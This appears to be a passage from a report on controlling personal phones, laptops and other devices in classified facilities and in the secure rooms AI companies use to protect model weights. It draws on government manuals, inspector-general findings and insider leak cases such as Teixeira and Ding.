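On arrival, the engineer shows government-issued identification, and the visitor log records the engineer's name, organization, citizenship, purpose, contact and arrival time. If staff cannot verify a clearance, the engineer may still come in under escort but may not see or discuss anything classified. Because the job involves maintaining a system, Chapter 11 requires a technically knowledgeable escort.

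The laptop needs the accrediting official's approval to enter, and the official will probably refuse. The agency can install the same tools on one of its own computers, so the mission doesn't require this particular laptop.

But suppose the tools are licensed only for the engineer's laptop, and the accrediting official is willing to admit it once a technician has removed its camera, microphone and wireless card. If the wireless chip is soldered in place, the laptop may not connect. If the technician can remove the card, the card goes into a locker and the laptop meets the first condition.

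The authorizing official for the file server then decides whether to approve the connection. A sensible approval would be narrow. It could cover one afternoon and one labeled cable, and limit the laptop to a network port that reaches only the broken server. Staff would first scan the laptop for malware and check that its software is up to date, which is roughly what AC-20(1) requires. If the engineer refuses these checks, the official has no good basis for trusting the laptop.

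The engineer will also want to leave with the crash logs, and the facility must have procedures for storage media that leave a SCIF. Crash logs can contain file names and fragments of the data the server was processing. If someone had saved a classified document on that server by mistake, part of it could be on the engineer's laptop. Staff would have to review the logs before the laptop leaves, and keep its drive if they find anything classified. Many engineers would withdraw the request if they knew about the review and that they could lose the drive.

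It is better to refuse the personal laptop and still get the server fixed. The supplier arranges a temporary license and sends the tools in advance, staff scan them and install them on an agency computer, and the engineer runs the tests with the escort alongside. The agency reviews the logs before sending them to the supplier. Preparation takes a few days, so the facility should tell suppliers about these steps when they book the visit.

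### What to offer instead

People who need a device for their work may find a way around the rules if their request is simply refused. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) describes how some Defense Department staff used personal laptops, printers and phones for work at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic because parts of the department were not ready for mass telework. A separate report from the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) summarizes a case in Romania, where US Air Force staff who managed supplies for Ukraine sent official information from personal devices. The investigators attributed this partly to a lack of equipment for communicating through approved channels.

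The Inspector General recommended that the department supply approved tools that meet people's needs and are easy to use. The department's chief information officer partially agreed, and acknowledged that current tools do not fully meet military commands' need to share unclassified messages securely with coalition partners. Shortages like this don't excuse breaking the rules, but they make violations more likely. A security officer who refuses a device should therefore ask what the person wanted it for, because four substitutes cover most needs.

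Issuing a device works well for someone who needs a computer. Ideally the device is already connected to the unclassified network by cable and has no radio, camera or microphone, so nobody has to take it apart to remove them. Issuing an ordinary laptop with working Wi-Fi would solve the problem of personal ownership, but the wireless problem would remain. For visitors, a facility can keep one or two spare machines and wipe them after each visit.

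Someone who needs the personal device itself, for instance to reach a bank or university email account, can use it somewhere else. At an AI company that follows the SL5 draft, this could be a desk in a Black Zone. The desk should be out of sight and earshot of the Red Zone, because a phone can record even without a network path. It should also be close to the lockers, because people will be tempted to skip a ten-minute walk.

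A hardware login token can replace a phone for people who need one only to log in. Many websites and company systems send a code to the user's phone or ask for approval in an app, and neither method works when the phone is in a locker. The simplest kind of token shows a changing numeric login code on a small screen and has no radio or USB plug. It resembles the calculators on the SCIF manual's low-risk list, although the manual does not mention tokens.

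The other common kind is a USB security key, which the user plugs into the computer. It resists phishing better, since it won't complete a login on a fake website. But USB devices are on the manual's list of restricted technologies, and some keys contain a short-range radio. A key that an employee bought would arguably be a personal device connecting to an unclassified system, so it would need to pass 10.B.1. The facility should issue the keys itself, choose a model without a radio, and preferably keep them in the room.

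The last substitute is a landline for emergencies. A parent may accept leaving a personal phone in a locker if the school can still reach someone at the facility. The landline has to meet the telephone rules in Chapter 11, which among other things ban answering machines that let a caller listen to the room. A landline that can't meet the security requirements may go only in an area where nobody holds classified discussions. It may be easier to put the landline at a desk outside, where someone answers it during working hours and brings in urgent messages. The facility should test the arrangement occasionally, because staff will stop trusting it after one missed emergency call.

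### The connections in Pete Hegseth's office

Two arrangements in Pete Hegseth's Pentagon office in early 2025, when he was Secretary of Defense, show how the rule on connecting applies in a difficult case. Journalists reported an unsecured internet line to a personal computer. Investigators separately described a system that let Hegseth operate his personal phone from his desk while it stayed outside.

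#### The reported internet line

Two people familiar with the internet line in Hegseth's office said it bypassed the Pentagon's security protocols so that he could use the messaging app Signal on a personal computer (Copp, 2025, *Sources say Hegseth had an unsecured internet line in office*). People in the industry call this a "dirty" line because it connects directly to the public internet without the Pentagon's filters.

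The same Associated Press story, carried by Scripps News as *Hegseth had an unsecured internet line set up in his office*, reports that Hegseth first went to a back area of the office where his devices could get Wi-Fi, then asked for a line at his desk. At times there were three computers around the desk: a personal one, one for classified information and one for sensitive defense information. Other Pentagon offices had also used such lines, particularly to monitor websites that the normal network would block.

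Two sources confirmed the line and the personal computer to ABC News (*Hegseth used Signal app connected to 'dirty line' on personal computer*, 2025). The Associated Press's sources were anonymous, and the two outlets may have spoken to the same people, so there may be fewer than four witnesses.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that Hegseth had never used Signal on his government computer. In a July 2025 statement to the Inspector General, Hegseth denied ever having unsecured connections in his government computer. Neither denial contradicts the press reports, which describe a personal computer. The DoD Office of Inspector General made no finding about the line in its report on Hegseth, so the evidence for it still comes from press reports.

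If the reports are accurate, and if the office was a SCIF, as Hegseth's statement implies, the personal computer first needed permission to be there and then had to meet both conditions of 10.B.1. The press accounts do not cover whether anyone removed its wireless card or whether an authorizing official approved the connection. Replacing Wi-Fi with a cable would have helped meet the first condition only if the radio was also disconnected.

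10.B.1 is presumably meant to cover a bare internet line. One could argue that such a line is not an "information system", but that reading would exempt the least protected connection in the room. Even if the rule applies, it has a weakness, because its hardware condition concerns only the personal device and does not require a firewall or filter on the network. A laptop with no radio could meet that condition while connected to an unfiltered public line. Preventing this would depend entirely on the judgment of the authorizing official and of those who apply Chapter 11 to the line.

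#### The phone outside the office

The evidence for the other arrangement is better. Members of the Secretary's communications team told investigators they had built a system to mirror his personal phone. A cable ran from the phone, which stayed outside, to a keyboard, mouse and monitor in his office. They provided photographs and said they put the system into use on February 27, 2025. Officials had removed it by late April, around the time the press reported the internet line.

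Hegseth confirmed that he had asked for access to his phone so he could "more easily receive non-official communications during the workday". He called the resulting system a "compliant solution", and the communications team also said it met the department's security requirements. Investigators from the DoD Office of Inspector General never saw the system in operation and concluded that they could not determine whether it complied.

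Some press accounts may describe this system. The Daily Beast's *Pete Hegseth Got a Dirty Line to Spill Secret Battle Plans* summarizes a Washington Post report in which three sources alleged that Hegseth had "cloned" Signal from his phone and had it installed on a second office computer. A monitor displaying a phone's contents, with a keyboard, could look like a second computer to a visitor. This is only a guess, and it would not explain the separate internet line.

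Keeping the phone outside satisfies the SCIF manual's rules on entry. Whether 10.B.1 also applies depends on whether a keyboard, mouse and monitor inside the room count as an unclassified information system. If they do, the arrangement clearly fails, because the phone's radio had to be on for Hegseth to receive messages. If they are only accessories to a computer outside the room, 10.B.1 may not cover them.

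The arrangement was probably safer than bringing the phone in, since a phone outside the room can't photograph a screen and is less likely to pick up a conversation. It was riskier than leaving the phone in a locker, because the cable connected the office to an online device that the department did not manage. Some monitors contain microphones, cameras or USB ports, and a cable through the wall can conduct stray signals. An official asked to approve such a system would need to know exactly what the cable could carry, and the public report does not include that.

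The Inspector General's firmest finding about the phone was that Hegseth broke a department rule against using a personal device for official business and an unapproved app for nonpublic information. On March 15, 2025, he used the phone to send a Signal group the aircraft types and timings of air strikes in Yemen about two hours before the first strikes. The details matched an email that US Central Command had classified as secret. The investigators found that he had broken the rule even though they accepted that he had the authority to decide that the information did not need classification. Their finding does not depend on any connection to an office system. By his own account, Hegseth typed the details into the chat, which no restriction on cables or radios would have prevented.

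An AI company's executives may well ask for a similar arrangement if they have to leave their phones outside a Red Zone. The company can avoid arguing over what counts as an information system by banning any cable between a personal device and equipment in the zone, wherever the device is.

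## Checking compliance and handling a breach

A forbidden device can stay in a secure room for a long time without anyone acting on it. The Department of Energy's *Managing Controlled Articles in Security Areas* (2025) describes two test cameras that an employee installed in a vault-type room, a strengthened room where staff use and store classified material. The cameras pointed at terminals authorized for classified work and streamed video over an unclassified network. They stayed for more than a year because nobody opened an inquiry when they were first reported. After a second report, staff quickly walked through all the vault-type rooms on the site and found dozens of unauthorized devices.

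### Checks at the door

Signs and lockers are the cheapest check, and they help people who have forgotten what they are carrying. A sign that shows only a phone isn't enough, because the Department of Energy has found Bluetooth in shoes, cups and coffee pots, and some owners did not know it was there. The department advises sites to review whether people still notice their signs and to consider automatic alerts before the entrance.

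The position of the lockers also matters, because a phone in a locker can still record people who talk next to it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires people to leave banned devices outside rooms used for special access programs, which add restrictions beyond ordinary classification. If storage outside the building would create a terrorism risk or a dangerous crowd, officials may set aside an area just inside the entrance. Nobody may hold sensitive discussions there, and the devices must be switched off and kept in opaque, sealed containers. A company with lockers in its lobby could sensibly copy these conditions.

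These rooms must also have procedures for inspecting bags and vehicles on the way in and out. A lawyer must review any procedure for inspecting people before guards use it. The U.S. Navy (2023) tells commanders to conduct routine, random searches of belongings at SCIF entrances and exits.

Random searches are much better at catching repeated violations than single ones. If guards search one person in ten, someone who smuggles in a phone once has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a search, while someone who wears a smartwatch to work every day has an 88 percent chance of being searched at least once in 20 working days. A facility that worries about a planned theft therefore needs to search everyone, at least at the doors to its most sensitive rooms.

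### Registers, agreements and training

A guard who finds a laptop in a secure room should be able to check a register to see whether anyone approved it, and a label on the device makes that lookup unnecessary. According to Air Force Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024), the Defense Department's records for classified mobile devices should include the user's name and agency, the type of device, its serial and phone numbers, the classification of the data on it, and the conditions of use. A register of personal devices could use most of the same fields, plus the mitigations and an expiry date.

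The audit behind that article found incomplete or inaccurate records at the Defense Information Systems Agency, US European Command and two parts of US Special Operations Command. The DoD Office of Inspector General attributed the problems partly to the surge in demand for mobile devices during the pandemic. These were government devices approved for classified data, so the audit isn't evidence about personal phones. But an organization that keeps poor records of its own classified devices probably won't keep better records of employees' hearing aids.

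Expiry dates on device approvals need a named person to enforce them. One Energy Department site limits every approval to a year but never assigned anyone to handle renewals, so the devices stay indefinitely. Very few of the department's sites have a procedure for removing a device that is no longer needed.

Staff should also check that a mitigation was actually carried out. An Energy Department employee discovered by accident that the microphone in a government laptop was recording. The vendor was supposed to have physically disabled it, and the laptop had been in the security area for more than a year. A wider review of the site found more laptops with the same fault. Someone has to test the machine, because a receipt or a purchasing rule is poor evidence that a radio or microphone has been removed or disabled.

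The SCIF manual's seizure agreement covers only people whose devices enter under a mitigation program, so someone who smuggles in a phone has never signed one. An AI company should ask everyone who works in a restricted room to sign a seizure agreement, whether or not they plan to bring in a device. The agreement should specify who may examine the phone, what they may look for, how long they may keep it, and what happens to any private material they find. If an employee has not signed, the company can still refuse them further access to the room.

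Training for special access programs takes place before or during a person's first briefing and at least once a year after that. It must cover lessons from recent incidents, and the Department of Defense prefers face-to-face sessions. The training needs local detail because the rules differ from room to room. The department's 2025 manual allows personal fitness trackers and health rings in special access rooms if they have no microphone, camera, cellular connection, Wi-Fi or storage that the user can open. The Navy's 2023 message lists the same kinds of device among those that pose an unacceptable risk in SCIFs. Someone who works in both kinds of room could easily break the SCIF rule by following the special access one.

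### Self-inspections and visits from outside

The security officer of a special access room must inspect it at least once a year, using the same checklist as outside inspectors. The officer writes a 60-day plan to correct any faults. The organization's commander, or the responsible manager at a contractor, signs the report. Outside inspectors come at least every two years and may arrive unannounced.

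A facility is rated "unsatisfactory" if its faults have led or would probably lead to a compromise, and the affected operations must stop until the facility fixes the faults. A "marginal" rating leads to another inspection of the weak areas within 90 days. Officials may not relabel a failed inspection as an advisory visit to keep the result off the record.

*Information Assurance* (2025), reproduced on the website STIG Viewer, is a December 2025 Defense Department checklist for inspecting areas with classified systems. The inspector first checks that nobody is using unauthorized phones, laptops or similar devices near classified equipment. If the site permits any such devices, the inspector asks for the authorizing official's written approval and for evidence that a TEMPEST specialist has assessed the area and that the site has followed the specialist's recommendations. Failing this check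 counts as medium severity. A separate check, in which the inspector walks around looking for unauthorized devices connected to the classified network, counts as high severity.

Both checks rely heavily on what an inspector can see, so they would miss a phone in a jacket pocket or a memory stick that someone removed before the visit. Self-inspections can also miss devices because inspectors may not look for them. The Department of Energy found that many self-inspections concentrate on document markings and the forms for safes, and it had to remind sites to check for unauthorized devices.

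In another Energy Department case, the manager who should have been checking a restricted room could not enter without first telling the employees inside, who then let him in. The employees brought in unauthorized devices and broke other security rules. AI companies that strictly limit who may enter the rooms around their model weights could create the same problem, so at least one person outside the team should be able to enter without warning.

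#### What the counts leave out

It is hard to tell how often people break device rules, because public statistics rarely separate devices from other violations. *Industrial Security* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers contractors with access to classified information. It reports that the responsible defense agency made more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and recorded 815 violations, of which GAO classes 58.9 percent, or about 480, as data spills. The other categories include improper storage and physical loss, but none is for phones or other devices. A phone in a secure room could fall under "other", or never appear in the figures if nobody proved that information leaked.

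The Department of Energy's figure of "dozens" is closer to a real count, but it can't be converted to a rate without the number of rooms or people. The department has seen device incidents, including unreported ones, rise over several years. Its list of security enforcement cases includes unauthorized devices at Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which are nuclear weapons laboratories with professional guards and cleared staff. An AI company that has just introduced a phone ban should therefore expect violations too, and if it records none in the first year, the most likely explanation is that nobody is checking for them.

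### What wireless detectors find and miss

A wireless detector picks up the radio signals that phones, watches and earbuds send out. A facility places several sensors around a room. Software identifies the type of signal and estimates where it came from, usually by comparing its strength at each sensor. Staff then check the result against the register so that an approved hearing aid doesn't set off an alarm.

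The detector company Bastille advertises a system that monitors frequencies from 100 megahertz to 7.125 gigahertz without transmitting. That range includes Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and most mobile phone signals, but not the very high frequencies that some 5G networks use. Bastille's accuracy claims are a reason to ask for a trial, but they don't show that the product works in a particular building. Its *Wireless in SCI Environments* (2025) wrongly describes ICD 124, the directive on medical devices, as a policy on finding surveillance equipment, so a buyer should also check the company's account of the rules.

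These sensors detect radio signals, so they miss a phone that is switched off or in airplane mode with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth off, even while it records a meeting. They also miss USB sticks, and ordinary cameras and voice recorders with no radio. This is a serious limit because a careful thief, unlike an employee who has forgotten about a watch, will turn the radio off. The phones in some of the covert-channel experiments could also have received data without transmitting, then sent it on later.

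Shielded walls reduce false alarms by blocking signals from phones in the corridor, but they can also make a phone inside the room harder to detect. A phone that can't receive a tower's signal generally doesn't transmit to one, so in a well-shielded room it may be detectable only through Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

Metal detectors and searches can find a phone that is switched off, though a metal detector also reacts to keys and belt buckles. A facility that can afford only one measure should probably choose a guard and a metal detector at the door over radio sensors. Radio sensors are more useful as a second layer because they keep working after people have gone in.

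Someone also has to act on the alarm. The Washington Times (2022) reports that a former FBI employee alleged misconduct to members of Congress over a security sweep of a SCIF on the floor where the bureau's most senior officials work. He described "dozens of strong Bluetooth signals" and several phones in use on desks, and said the area's chief security officer then ordered him to stop. This is one person's account, and Bluetooth signals can come from headsets as well as phones. If it is accurate, the equipment worked but the people in charge did not want to know what it found. An AI company can reduce that risk by sending alarms to someone who doesn't report to the room's occupants.

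#### The Pentagon's 2023 order

The Defense Department ordered wider use of detectors after Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord. Clark (2023) reports in *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review* that Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, issued the order after a 45-day review of the department's security. According to DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, every part of the department had to create a program for detecting electronic devices in SCIFs and special access rooms. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems gives September 30, 2024 as the deadline for the detection systems.

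Public documents contain little sign that this has happened. The Navy's July 2023 message carrying out parts of the order requires random searches and repeats the ban on personal devices but doesn't mention detectors. The special access manual's section on electronic devices, issued more than three months after the reported deadline, doesn't require them either. The December 2025 checklist still has inspectors look for devices by eye, although it covers classified areas in general, not only SCIFs.

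This evidence is indirect, since a military command would have good reasons not to publish where its sensors are. Some rooms very likely have them. But there seems to be no public count of equipped rooms or published audit of the order, so an AI company can't cite the Pentagon as proof that detectors work on a large scale.

### When someone finds a phone inside

If a researcher notices a colleague's phone on a desk in a Red Zone, people nearby should stop any sensitive conversation and lock their screens. Someone from security should note the time and the phone's position, then move the phone out of earshot. The owner should not unlock it or delete anything.

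Switching the phone off stops any recording, but a modern phone protects more of its data after a restart, which can make it harder to examine. Leaving it on lets someone erase it remotely. A bag that blocks radio signals prevents that, but the microphone may still be working. The facility should choose a procedure in advance with whoever will examine the phone.

For special access programs, the Department of Defense sets a deadline for each of the next steps.

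| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | The organization's leadership, to the program's security officer | Immediately if possible, within 24 hours of discovery |
| Send the first inquiry report, with a recommendation | The program's security officer | 10 business days after notification |
| Decide what happens to the person's access for now | The office that oversees the program | 7 business days after receiving the report |
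| Send the final report | The program's security officer | 30 business days after notification, unless extended |
| Give the final decision | The office that oversees the program | 14 business days after receiving the final report |

The inquiry has to establish when, where and how the incident happened, who or what caused it, which information was involved, and whether that information was compromised. A company could work faster, since it has fewer offices to consult, but it should keep the 24-hour limit. It should replace any passwords and keys that a camera could have captured as soon as possible, because they may still be valid.

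#### How an examination can go wrong

The Department of Energy looked into repeated device incidents at Los Alamos reported between October 2023 and February 2024. Its letter to the laboratory's operator (Department of Energy, 2024) describes how security staff handled phones. They asked the owner whether any classified work or conversation had taken place nearby. With the owner's permission, they checked the phone for an active call or for photographs taken during that time. If they found nothing, they closed the matter. The laboratory had no procedure for confiscating a phone if they did find classified information.

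This method depends on the honesty of the person under suspicion, and it would miss deleted photographs, a sound recording, or spyware the owner doesn't know about. The department recommended that technical experts help evaluate the phones, and that staff ask people such as the owner's supervisor how often classified work went on in the area. The operator had traced the incidents to human error, but the department suggested a more rigorous analysis. "Human error" doesn't explain much, because the laboratory's own instructions for bringing in devices were incomplete.

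At other Energy Department sites, the decision to open an inquiry sometimes depended on whether the phone had been inside for a few minutes or several hours. That is a poor way to judge harm, because someone can take a photograph in a second, and a locked phone may sit in a bag all day without recording anything.

Examining a phone can prove that it holds a recording, but can rarely prove that no data left it. The assessment should therefore start with what the phone's camera and microphone could have recorded. An AI company can replace an exposed encryption key in an afternoon, which is easier than establishing whether the camera was on. It can't replace a training method that people discussed near the phone, so a possible recording of a conversation may need a longer investigation than a possible photo of a screen.

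#### Honest mistakes and deliberate removal

The company should contain the incident in the same way whatever the owner intended, because spyware can use a forgotten phone as easily as a smuggled one. Intent matters when the company decides on sanctions. The breach is more likely to have been accidental if the owner reported the device promptly, handed it over, and had no unusual activity on company systems that day. Hiding the device, connecting it to a computer, or deleting files after someone noticed it suggests that the breach was deliberate. None of these signs is conclusive, since a frightened employee may delete an embarrassing photograph that has nothing to do with work.

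Under the special access manual, the person may keep full access after the first report, perhaps on condition of extra training, or may temporarily lose current access or the chance to get more. After the final report, officials may restore access, suspend it, end it for cause or revoke it permanently. The person can ask for the decision to be reconsidered and normally receives a written explanation.

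The Navy treats any unauthorized personal device in a SCIF as a security incident, and the person responsible can lose their access. The rule is clear, but harsh penalties for mistakes can discourage people from admitting them. An AI company would probably learn about more breaches if it promised retraining for a first mistake that is promptly reported, and reserved dismissal for people who hide a device or repeatedly ignore the rule.

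### Whether a device ban would have stopped known leaks

Teixeira's leak prompted the order on detectors, but a detector would probably not have caught it. He worked in IT at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod and had access to classified systems. According to the FBI's affidavit, a member of his Discord group told investigators that Teixeira began by posting text he had typed out. He then worried that colleagues would catch him transcribing at work, so he took documents home and photographed them there.

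A ban on phones in the room would not have prevented this, because the documents left on paper. Searches at the exit, limits on printing, or a firmer response from Teixeira's supervisors could have prevented it. Prosecutors' filings show that in September 2022 his superiors saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put a note in his pocket. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of retaining and transmitting national defense information, and a federal judge sentenced him that November to 15 years in prison. At a court-martial in 2025, he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received a dishonorable discharge.

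Bastille's *Lessons from Another Classified Data Leak Via Cellphone* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a personal phone played a larger part. A civilian employee of US Central Command, a retired Army colonel, pleaded guilty to using his own phone to transmit classified information and received a 24-month sentence. Bastille sells phone detectors, so it has an interest in publicizing such cases. Banning phones from a facility can keep someone from photographing a screen, but not from remembering the information and typing it at home.

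The case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding is closer to what an AI developer fears. According to the indictment, Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes app on his company-issued MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them over Google's network to a personal cloud account. The material described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. Most of the uploads took place over about a year from May 2022, and Google discovered them only after investigating later uploads in December 2023.

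Every step took place on an approved laptop or in an online account, so taking away Ding's phone would have changed nothing. Banning personal accounts and blocking uploads to them would have been much more useful. Ding also got around a physical check. According to the indictment, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, which made it look as though he was at work. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which carry up to 15 years each, and seven of stealing trade secrets.

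xAI's claims against Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, are less settled. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the company alleged that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to at least one personal storage system shortly before he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI. It also alleged that he tried to cover his tracks by deleting browser history and system logs. In September 2025, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor. Temporary orders of this kind limit possible harm while a case goes on, and this one did not establish that Li had stolen anything.

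A ban on connecting personal devices could have stopped the alleged copying only if Li's personal storage was a drive and the laptop's ports were set to block it. If the storage was an online account, he would have needed no device of his own. A company can guard against both by blocking unapproved drives and uploads on its laptops, and by reviewing an employee's recent file transfers on the day they resign.
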